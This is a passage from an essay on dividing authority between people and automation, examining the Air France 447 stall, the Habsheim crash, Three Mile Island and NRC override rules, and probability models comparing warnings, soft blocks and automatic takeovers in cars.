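On 1 June 2009, the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 iced up over the Atlantic. The aircraft's automation detected that its data were unreliable, stopped using them and left the flying to the pilots, much as the redesigned MCAS does. The sensors recovered within about a minute, and nothing else was wrong with the aircraft. But the pilots stalled it without realising, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

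### Two ways to stop a pilot from stalling

In an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers follow rules called control laws, which the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within its "flight envelope", the range of speeds and attitudes in which it flies safely. For example, they put a hard block on the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, the computers no longer limit the angle of attack, and the pilot gets only a stall warning. In direct law, the stick controls the surfaces directly, with no protections.

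The A330 has three independent systems for measuring airspeed, and the flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers switch to alternate law.

This works well when one sensor fails, but when two readings are wrong, the computers can reject the correct one. If ice makes two systems read 100 and 105 knots while the third correctly reads 275, the middle value is 105 and the correct reading looks faulty. The computers therefore also switch to alternate law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

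On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, the control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed the limit. This is a soft block, with physical effort as the confirmation, and it leaves room for situations the designers didn't foresee. Airbus's hard limit lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull fully back without having to judge how much the wing can take, but pilots may come to rely on a limit that disappears when the sensors fail.

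### The complaint after Habsheim

The best-known complaint about Airbus's hard block concerns Air France flight 296. On 26 June 1988, the almost new A320 flew past an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, with 130 passengers on board. The crew had planned a slow pass at 100 feet, according to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 296*. The aircraft went lower and hit trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

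The captain pulled back on the stick before the impact, and critics complained that the computers had not let the nose rise as far as the pilot wanted. AeroXplorer's *The A320's First Passenger Flight Ended Horribly* explains that the protection activated at an angle of attack of 14.5 degrees and capped the angle at 17.5, and that the crew could not switch it off. The cap leaves a margin below the stall that a pilot certain to hit the trees might reasonably want to use.

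The investigating commission attributed the crash to how the crew had flown the pass. The causes quoted by Aviation Safety Network include engines at idle and go-around power applied too late. The commission also thought the crew may have missed visual and audible cues about their height, if they had not deliberately descended below 100 feet.

This answer is persuasive because a wing at its maximum safe angle cannot make an aircraft climb without enough thrust, and jet engines take several seconds to build up power from idle. Raising the nose further might have briefly produced a little more lift, but it would also have added drag and risked a stall just above the trees. According to AeroXplorer, the captain had also planned to disable a separate function that automatically applies full power at a high angle of attack. If so, the crew had given up the automatic help they most needed. Raising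 the nose a few more degrees might have made the impact less severe, but that is a much weaker complaint than the claim that the computers caused the crash.

### From 35,000 feet to the sea

Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots. At about 2 a.m. (UTC) the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The one flying had 807 hours on that type of aircraft, and the one monitoring had 4,479. They were at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and light turbulence.

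An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. The faster it flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air. On Flight 447, ice crystals collected in the probes faster than the heaters could melt them, which lowered the measured pressure and therefore the indicated speed. The BEA notes that such blockages usually clear in a minute or two.

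| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot took control, and the computers switched to alternate law |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display became correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots |
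| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, and the stall warning stopped soon afterwards |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying corrected with large sideways movements of the stick and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

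An aircraft can climb that fast at such a height only by giving up speed. At 237 metres per second (about 460 knots through the air), a climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, with no extra energy from the engines would reduce its speed to

√(237² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 196 metres per second,

a loss of about 80 knots. The A330 had little speed to spare. In cruise, its angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the stall warning, which corresponds to roughly 40 knots of indicated speed.

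The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. When the stall warning sounded, the flying pilot applied full power and pulled back again, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute. The engines were working normally, but the angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees and stayed at or above 35 in every valid reading after that.

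### Why the crew never recognised the stall

The flying pilot may have first pulled on the stick in response to a false reading. The altimeter uses the measured speed to correct its reading, so when that measurement dropped, the displayed altitude fell by about 300 feet. The BEA suggests that the pilot may have been trying to regain that height. This could explain the first pull, but not why the pilot kept the nose up. The investigators considered several other explanations, including a wish to climb out of the cloud, but could not establish what the pilot was trying to do. The error may have begun as a slip, in which the pilot pulled harder than intended.

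Failing to recognise the stall was a mistake, and some of the evidence available to the flying pilot seemed to point to excessive speed instead. Shortly after the stall warning stopped, the pilot said they seemed to be going too fast, reduced power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, but pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well. One message on the screen gave a maximum speed, but no message gave a minimum. An arrow on the speed display had also briefly indicated acceleration, because the reading jumped as the ice cleared.

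In the dark, the monitoring pilot had little chance of seeing the stick inputs that caused the climb. Airbus sidesticks are at the pilots' sides and do not move together, whereas a 777's control columns are linked. The monitoring pilot therefore noticed the error only from the climb itself, and turned back to the failure messages once the nose began to come down. Later this pilot took control without warning, and the flying pilot took it back almost immediately, also without saying anything.

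The captain returned to the cockpit with a fresh view of the problem, something that had helped operators in Woods's nuclear simulators. But he had not seen the climb, and by then the aircraft was back near its original altitude. The copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. Like them, he never identified the stall.

The computers detected the sudden fall in several speed readings but displayed no message about it. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. Goodenough's rule requires an operation to report the condition it finds, so that the invoker can choose a response. The A330's crew had to work out the condition from a changing list of its effects. They noticed the missing speeds anyway, but neither copilot called for the unreliable-speed procedure. In their simulator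 training a few months earlier, the fault had appeared without any of these messages.

The flight director may also have encouraged the wrong response. Its crossbars show the pilot where to point the nose. They disappeared when the measured speeds differed and returned automatically when two speeds matched. When they returned, they guided the pilot towards a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later 1,400. These targets were probably the aircraft's rates of climb when the bars returned. If so, following the bars would have continued the error. Just as the stall warning began, the bars showed a target slightly above the nose's current position. The BEA could not confirm that the pilot was following them.

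### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The false speeds also cut the stall warning short. The warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is lower at high speed. Seconds after the autopilot disconnected, it sounded twice, but only very briefly, because the iced probes made the aircraft appear slow, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and silenced the warning. The BEA thinks these short bursts may have led the crew to doubt later warnings.

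The next stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning then stopped because the aircraft was so deeply stalled that all the measured speeds had become invalid. When the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. The designers wanted to prevent false warnings and probably did not expect an A330 to fly that slowly.

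As a result, the stall warning returned when the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, because the angle of attack fell and the readings became valid again. It stopped when he raised the nose. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling back. The intermittent warning made the captain's task much harder, but it can't explain why the crew did nothing effective during the first 54 seconds. The BEA considers that it was probably too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent.

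### How other crews handled the same failure

The BEA examined 13 other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, unexpectedly handing control back to the crew. None of the crews followed the unreliable-speed procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Even so, they generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude by holding a cruise attitude, except in five cases where they deliberately descended to gain a margin. In this small group, crews could survive the handback without the right diagnosis as long as they kept the aircraft steady.

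The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a partly overlapping set of 17 incidents, many crews thought the warning was inconsistent with their situation. Fewer crews pulled up sharply, but the crew of Air France 447 were not the only ones who did. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They pushed forward strongly when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

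These flights cannot show how often such a handback ends in an accident, because the investigators used only incidents for which they had enough data. But the flights do undermine the safety assessment's assumption that pilots would quickly identify a total loss of speed information and use the procedure. Partly because of this assumption, the assessment rated the failure as "major", the same rating Boeing gave to an unwanted activation of MCAS. After the accident, test pilots from EASA, the European regulator, repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed the rating, but unlike an airline crew, they knew the failure was coming.

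### Alarms that operators look past

Pilots can miss an alarm even when it works properly. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe flight-simulator experiments in which a conflict with the automation took up so much of the operators' attention that they neglected visual or audible alarms. Tessier and Dehais call this "attentional tunnelling".

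The researchers' own experiment used a ground robot. The operator took manual control to identify a target on a video display, and the experimenter then triggered a battery failure. The robot began to return to base by itself, and the screen indicated this in three ways: the battery icon turned from green to orange, the control-mode indicator blinked, and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 operators did not notice. Eye tracking showed that they had not looked at any of the three indications, and they kept trying to steer the robot towards the target while it was returning to base.

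In a second experiment, with 11 people, the software replaced the video for four seconds with a message saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine people immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time to finish.

The difference is large for such small groups, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from removing the video, because the second message was also much clearer than the original alarms. Those alarms were fairly subtle, and one was written in green, which usually means all is well. Replacing the display is a false intervention if the operator needed it at that moment. Losing the video feed for four seconds matters little with a slow robot, but a pilot flying by hand in cloud depends on the attitude display.

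The software could intervene less often if it detected tunnelling first. Tessier and Dehais tried to detect it with a score that combined eye movements and heart rate. But in both examples they present, the score reached its highest level during manual control, before the battery alarm, including for the operator who later noticed the conflict. The score may therefore detect concentration, which the task often requires.

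### New probes, training and displays

Air France began replacing the probes with a newer model on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished the fleet by 11 June. EASA had earlier examined the icing incidents and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. After the accident it banned the older Thales model from A330s and A340s and allowed no more than one of the newer Thales probes on each aircraft. The lost aircraft's probes had exceeded the certification requirements, but the BEA found that those requirements did not represent conditions at high altitude. In 2011 EASA proposed standards that included ice crystals.

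Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-speed procedure at high altitude. In the summer of 2009 Air France added a simulator session that covered both, along with approaches to a stall and landing without airspeed readings. The BEA also wanted training to include surprise, because pilots know what is coming in a familiar scenario, but it is hard to keep an exercise surprising once every crew has heard about it.

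For the displays, the BEA recommended that EASA consider:

- a specific message when the computers detect this type of speed failure;
- a visual stall indication to go with the sound;
- a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds;
- flight directors that the crew must switch back on, and that never contradict the stall warning.

It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. It did not recommend linking the sidesticks.

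Airbus also offers a backup speed scale, which uses the angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is flying too slowly or too fast. On the A330, crews have to switch off all three air data systems to use it, and it is intended for altitudes below 25,000 feet. It would have been little help to a crew at 35,000 feet who had not yet worked out what was wrong.

### Could the machine have kept control?

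The strongest evidence that a computer could have kept flying the aircraft comes from the BEA's simulation of the first 54 seconds or so. Without the flying pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. A computer could have held the wings level and the nose steady using the inertial sensors, which do not depend on the Pitot probes, and set a suitable thrust from a table. Pilots following the unreliable-speed procedure do much the same. The computer would not have had to do this for long, since the longest continuous loss of valid speed readings in the 13 other incidents lasted three minutes and 20 seconds.

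Freezing the controls would not have been enough. The automatic thrust system had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected and locked the engines at 84% of their rated fan speed, but level flight needed about 95%. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust can slow down until it stalls, even if nobody moves the stick. The computer would have had to choose a new thrust setting, and a wrong value for the aircraft's weight or the air temperature would have caused the same problem more slowly.

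The case for disconnecting is that a computer may not be able to detect when its data are good again. Crews re-engaged the autopilot on seven of the 13 flights, and on two of those it re-engaged using speeds that agreed with each other but were wrong. On two flights where automatic thrust stayed on, engine power swung between 48% and 100%. In December 2010 EASA warned that the autopilot might pitch the aircraft up or down uncontrollably, so it told crews not to re-engage it until the speeds had been credible for 30 seconds. These are good reasons for a computer to stop using the speeds, but they don't rule out a simpler mode that doesn't need them.

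Keeping the hard limit on angle of attack would have been harder. The angle-of-attack sensors still worked, but the safe limit depends on speed, and ice had made the speed readings unreliable. A cautious limit would have been about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruise angle. Turbulence caused nearly all the stall warnings on the other flights, and with that limit each warning could have become an unnecessary nose-down command, as with MCAS. A limit of around 10 degrees would have allowed severe shaking, but it might have kept the angle from reaching 40 degrees.

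A temporary mode that holds pitch and thrust therefore seems feasible with the data the A330 had, although the simulation covers less than a minute in fairly light turbulence. The mode would also give pilots even less practice at taking over, a drawback Bainbridge would recognise. If the airspeed readings did not return, the crew would still have to fly by hand, but they could start with a steady aircraft and a message explaining what had failed.

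## Three Mile Island: operators who cut back a correct automatic response

On Air France 447, the automation disconnected and left the crew to fly. On 28 March 1979, the automation at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania responded correctly to a leak by pumping in cooling water. The operators cut the flow because they believed the reactor already held too much water, and part of the core melted. Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide when, if ever, operators should be allowed to stop a safety system.

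### A leak that looked like too much water

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water past the fuel under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Steam generators pass the heat to a second circuit, which drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the first circuit, normally holds water beneath a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer.

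A preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) begins at about 4 a.m., when the second circuit lost its supply of water. The first circuit heated up, and within six seconds a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure. The reactor shut down a few seconds later, but radioactive decay in its fuel kept producing heat. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant escaped. In the control room the valve appeared to have closed, because its indicator light showed the command sent to it rather than its actual position.

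After two minutes, the pressure had fallen far enough to start the high-pressure injection pumps, which force water into the reactor in an emergency. But the pressurizer level was rising fast and soon went off the top of its scale. The operators stopped one pump four and a half minutes into the accident and a second six minutes later.

The level rose because water moved up towards the open valve at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The gauge could therefore read full while the reactor was losing water.

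The operators could have detected the boiling from two other readings they had, pressure and temperature, but they would have needed a table to compare them. Fifteen seconds into the accident, the pressure was 450 pounds per square inch (psi) above the point at which the water would boil. After six minutes, it had dropped to 1,350 psi, and the water leaving the core was at 584°F (307°C), the boiling point at that pressure.

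### Why the crew cut the flow

Operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion, a small change in the water's volume or temperature can cause a large swing in pressure. This rule was sound when the pressurizer's water level reflected the amount of water in the reactor, as it normally did.

Another crew had already made the same error. Mike Derivan was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a loss of feedwater led to a stuck-open relief valve. The operators also cut back injection, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Their reactor had been running at only 9% power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the fuel was undamaged. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan defends the Three Mile Island crew. He has an obvious reason to sympathise, but the fact that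 two crews at different plants made the same choice is good evidence that the training was at fault. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned colleagues in 1978 that operators might stop injection too early, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, lists eight human errors in the accident, three of them made before it began. One was running the plant with a relief valve that already leaked. Because of the leak, signs of flow through the valve looked normal, which made it harder to notice that the valve was stuck open.

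### How long each error lasted

| Error | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Backup feedwater valves left closed | Before the accident | 8 minutes into it |
| Open relief valve not recognised | About 15 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| Emergency injection cut back | 4.5 minutes | One pump restarted after 11–12 minutes, but injection then ran only intermittently |
| Main coolant pumps switched off | 1 hour 15 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | One restarted after 16 hours |

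The backup feedwater pumps were running within 30 seconds, but no water reached the steam generators because valves further along the pipes were closed. An operator found them and opened them. The closed valves were relatively easy to find because the steam generators were drying out even though the pumps were running.

The crew took much longer to find the open relief valve. One operator later testified that they closed a second valve in the same pipe because a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Another said they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The first account fits Woods's finding that operators often need an outsider to notice a wrong diagnosis, but if the second is right, the crew found the open valve largely by luck.

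By then the crew had made things worse by switching off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating. This was a reasonable way to protect the pumps if the reactor was full of water. But the pumps had been moving a mixture of water and steam past the fuel, and once they stopped, pockets of steam prevented the water from circulating naturally. The core began to heat up within about 20 minutes of the last pumps stopping.

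The crew still misunderstood the plant's condition after the leak was closed. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment building, and the pressure there jumped to 28 psi. Hanauer lists the failure to diagnose this among the errors.

### Would a hard block have helped?

A hard block that kept the injection pumps running would probably have prevented the disaster. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left emergency cooling on during the early stages.

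The NRC briefly came close to such a rule. On 1 April, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979) told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety features "without sufficient cause". This wording would hardly have stopped the crew at Three Mile Island, who believed they had sufficient cause. Four days later, Bulletin 79-05A removed the qualification. On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases where leaving a safety feature on would make the plant unsafe.

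Its example was damage to the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. Injected water is cold, and chilling hot steel while it is under high pressure can crack it. At Three Mile Island, injection water later cooled one part of the circuit to 150°F while the temperature at the core's outlet was above 620°F. A block that nobody could release might have protected the fuel in this accident, but it could break the vessel in a different one.

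These were instructions for procedures and training, so the pump switches still worked. But the bulletins also set conditions for stopping injection that did not depend on the operator's diagnosis. Injection had to continue until one of two conditions was met:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps had each been delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
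- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water throughout the circuit was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

Operators who stopped injection had to restart it if the 50°F margin disappeared. At Three Mile Island, the crew stopped the first pump after only two and a half minutes, and the margin was soon zero. The rule would have forbidden both cuts, even if nobody knew that the relief valve was open.

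The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980) describes a short circuit at Crystal River 3 in Florida in February 1980 that opened the relief valve and left about 70% of the plant's non-nuclear instruments dead or inaccurate. Injection started automatically, and the operator, without enough information to justify stopping it, left it on. The pressurizer filled completely, a safety valve lifted, and about 43,000 gallons of coolant spilled into the containment building. The NRC judged the decision to leave injection on correct. A spill inside a building designed to contain it is far less serious than a melted core, so continuing was the better default when the readings were unreliable, whereas for MCAS on the 737 MAX the better default was to stop.

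The opposite error occurred in January 1982 at Ginna, in New York State, where a tube in a steam generator burst. In this type of accident, coolant flows from the first circuit into the steam generator as long as the pressure in the first circuit is higher, and injection keeps that pressure up. The operators delayed stopping injection because they feared enlarging a steam bubble of unknown size in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, the continued injection overfilled the steam generator. The accident released small amounts of radioactive material. A hard block on stopping injection would have forced the same delay or a longer one.

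The new rules did not eliminate the original error either. In December 1991 at Crystal River 3, a valve was partly open while its lights showed it closed, and the reactor slowly lost pressure. The NRC found that an operator bypassed the automatic safeguards as the pressure fell, and that about six minutes passed before the bypass was removed and injection started. Rosenthal adds in *Human Performance Study Report Crystal River Unit 3 (12/8/91)* that the bypass also covered emergency feedwater, the emergency diesel generators and part of the containment's isolation.

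Operators need a way to bypass these systems, because they deliberately lower the pressure whenever they shut the plant down for maintenance. A soft block that required them to confirm the margin to boiling might have prevented the errors of 1979 while still allowing a crew to stop injection at Ginna. The block would need working pressure and temperature sensors, which Crystal River had largely lost in 1980.

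### The ten-minute rule

The nuclear industry divides work between people and machines mainly by time. In the usual arrangement, as Hanauer describes it, automatic systems shut down the chain reaction, start cooling the core and close the barriers that contain radioactive material. Operators control the later removal of heat. Designers may count on an operator's action only after a set interval.

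In the United States that interval was often ten minutes, but Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written basis for this "ten-minute rule". An American Nuclear Society working group began drafting a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against the first draft because it wanted more automation, and suggested much longer intervals, such as an hour.

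| Rule | Fairly common faults | Infrequent faults | Rarest, most severe faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal US practice | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Draft standard, 1976 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Draft tested in simulators, 1982 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

German rules are stricter and generally require automatic systems to manage for the first 30 minutes.

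Under the US draft, the interval runs from the first alarm and gives operators time to recover from the shock, diagnose the fault and plan a response. The designer must also allow time for the action and for the equipment to take effect:

time available = time until the safety limit − time until the alarm − time to act − equipment delay

Suppose a fault sets off an alarm after 30 seconds and would breach a safety limit after 15 minutes. The operator must use three switches, and the draft allows 45 seconds for each. The pump then needs two minutes to take effect. That leaves 10 minutes and 15 seconds, which is enough for an infrequent fault but not for one in the most severe category. For a fault in that category, the designer must automate the action or change the plant so that the fault develops more slowly.

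The rule ensures that a plant does not need a quick human response, but it does not stop operators from acting quickly. Bott and Haas note that the draft left out the consequences of wrong actions because including them would have made the problem unmanageable. At Three Mile Island, the crew stopped the first pump after four and a half minutes, well within the period when the design was not supposed to need them.

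### How fast crews respond in a simulator

*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) tested the intervals by recording 24 teams from three electricity companies as they dealt with ten simulated faults. A computer logged every switch. The researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble, usually an alarm, to the first correct action. They then estimated how long it would take for 95% of teams to respond.

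| Simulated fault | Time for 95% of teams to act | Interval in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged fuel | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Loss of outside power | 55 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Steam relief valve stuck open | 5 minutes 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Feedwater pump failure | 55 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Leaking condenser tube | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 6 minutes 27 seconds | 5 minutes |

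The last two exceeded the draft's interval, though for the loss of vacuum the time was measured from the fault itself, and all but one team responded before the alarm. Across the ten faults, response times had no clear relation to severity. Teams were quick when the alarm was specific and the response simple. They took longer over the relief valve partly because someone had to leave the main controls and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve had opened. Better displays, by shortening responses, might therefore improve them more reliably than a longer interval would. Beare and colleagues caution that the exercises probably caused little stress and so could not test whether people need longer in a frightening accident.

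The teams also knew that something was about to go wrong. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) compared simulator results with plant records and found that experienced crews at boiling water reactors, the type simulated here, responded six to seven times faster in the simulator. If that ratio applied to the slowest 5% of teams, a 55-second response would take at least five and a half minutes, and the response to the condenser leak would take more than half an hour. These estimates are rough because usable records were scarce and plant logs often round times to the minute. The gap between simulator and plant was small or absent for pressurised water reactors.

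A more basic limitation is that these experiments timed the first correct action. The Three Mile Island crew acted quickly but had misread the plant, which timing would not have revealed. Krois and Haas report that crews omitted about 5% of required steps across the experiments, and that error rates had no apparent relation to speed. Beare and colleagues did not try to estimate how often crews did something they should not have done, the kind of error that mattered most in 1979.

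### What changed in the control room

Some of the changes made the original fault less likely. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was set to open at a lower pressure than the pressure that triggered a reactor shutdown, so the valve opened first. Bulletin 79-05B asked plants to change these settings so that the reactor would normally shut down before the valve needed to open. Plants also had to lock the backup feedwater valves in the correct position or control them in a similar way.

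The NRC's safety advisers recommended a continuous display of how close the coolant was to boiling, which would have spared operators the comparison with a table. The NRC later required such displays, along with indicators of a relief valve's actual position. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) extended to another manufacturer's reactors the warning that the pressurizer could contain water when the reactor vessel was not full. Gauges for the water level in the vessel took longer to introduce. Ginna still had none in 1982, so its operators could not tell how large the steam bubble was.

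New emergency procedures set out how crews should respond to symptoms, such as a shrinking margin to boiling, before identifying the fault. Beare and colleagues thought this suited how operators work, since operators often act first and use the plant's response to help diagnose the fault. In 1980, the Crystal River crew kept injection at full flow until they could verify that the coolant was below boiling point, and the NRC credited new procedures and training with helping them.

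The NRC also required a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who could help the crew interpret an accident. Evidence that the advisors helped is limited. In simulator experiments described by Krois and Haas, supervisors with an advisor reported a significantly lower mental workload at a pressurised water reactor, but not in an earlier experiment at a boiling water reactor.

### Reactors designed to need no operator action

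Newer reactor designs give operators more time before they have to act. The Westinghouse AP1000 is designed to cool its core for 72 hours after an accident without operator action, using gravity, natural circulation and stored water. NuScale's small US460 reactor, which the NRC approved in May 2025, also relies on passive cooling. If a US design still depends on a manual action, the NRC expects the applicant to show by analysis and simulator trials that crews can complete it in time.

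The Part 53 rules that the NRC proposed for advanced reactors in October 2024 went further. Plants that needed no human action to keep an accident within safety limits could employ operators under a general licence instead of individual licences. To qualify, a plant's safety features had to work through inherent physical properties or have engineered protection against human failures. That condition addresses a risk the ten-minute rule does not, because a plant that can run safely without its operators for three days may still be vulnerable to an operator who turns off the cooling in the first five minutes.

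## Rules proposed for when to warn, block or take over

The nuclear industry's time limits suit plants whose faults engineers have analysed in advance. Other researchers have looked for rules that would apply to any system a person and a machine control together. The best-known of these rules lets the operator make the final decision.

### Final authority for the operator

Charles Billings argued for this rule in aviation. His *Human-centered aircraft automation* (1991) proposed guidelines for making automation as useful as possible to pilots "without compromising human authority". Dekker's *Human-centred automation for ATM* describes him as one of the main people behind the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of Alexander's incident reports. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design standards that credits Billings, requires that an automated system not remove the user from command,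 because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

Both reasons have some merit. It is unfair to blame pilots for a dive they had no practical way to stop. But people also make mistakes, so the second reason supports the rule only if the operator is more likely than the machine to be right when they disagree. The pilots fighting MCAS were right, but the crew at Three Mile Island was not.

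The rule still allows a takeover that the operator can cancel, such as one by Auto GCAS. Read strictly, it would forbid any block the operator can't override, including the limit that would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion order.

Current standards don't apply the rule consistently. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards and research, and treats human override as the final layer of control. Yet one NASA requirement in the collection requires a robot that passes a safety threshold to take protective action or ask the operator to take over safely. Specialists interviewed for the paper also described situations in which a robot must temporarily override a person, especially under time pressure.

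### Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for takeover

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that circumstances should determine whether the human has final authority. Even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to act. They compare warnings with automatic action in two cases. In the first, the driver fails to take a needed action, as when a distracted driver does not brake after the car ahead brakes hard. In the second, the driver begins a wrong action, such as changing lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind.

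When the driver fails to brake, the computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is doing nothing about it. Inagaki and Sheridan write U for a situation that really is unsafe and "U", in quotation marks, for the computer's judgement that it is. NA means that the driver is taking no action. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, and P("NA"|NA) the probability that it recognises inaction. If these judgements fail independently, the probability of a correct warning is their product. The driver must then initiate an action (IA), so

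P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

If the car brakes by itself, the last factor disappears:

P(takeover prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

Suppose that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of cases of inaction, and that 70% of drivers respond to the warning in time. The warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70, or 66%, of accidents, while the takeover prevents 94%. In this model a takeover always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because the probability that a driver responds to the warning in time, P(IA|warning), cannot exceed 1. But Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the automatic brakes always work properly.

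False interventions are equally frequent with either response because both follow from the same judgement. In a safe situation S, the probability of a false intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A needless warning irritates the driver, but needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision.

The lane-change case is harder for the computer, which must first infer what the driver is about to do, perhaps from frequent glances in the side mirror. It then checks whether the move is safe. If not, it can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (a soft block), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (a hard block). In the table's invented figures, the computer recognises 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of unsafe situations, and drivers abandon the manoeuvre 70% of the time after a warning and 85% when the wheel stiffens.

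| Response | Accidents prevented | Effect if the lane change was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 60% | Annoys the driver |
| Soft block | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 73% | Makes the driver push harder |
| Hard block | 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% | Prevents the lane change |

Silent blocks have an advantage over warnings when the computer misjudges what a driver intends. If it wrongly infers that the driver wants to change lanes, a block has no noticeable effect because the driver doesn't try to steer, but a warning would still sound.

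Inagaki and colleagues had already tested these responses in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about the hard block on lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They see the soft block as a possible compromise. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers on real roads, where the system could block a safe lane change, might object to the hard block even more.

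### Rare dangers and the cost of false interventions

The percentages above apply only when there is danger, which is rare on an ordinary drive. Inagaki and Sheridan's model leaves out how common danger is and how bad each error is, but both are easy to add.

Suppose that, of the situations in which the driver is not braking, 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the computer wrongly sees danger in 0.1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 such situations, it would on average intervene

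- correctly in 1 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94;
- falsely in 9,999 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 9.9.

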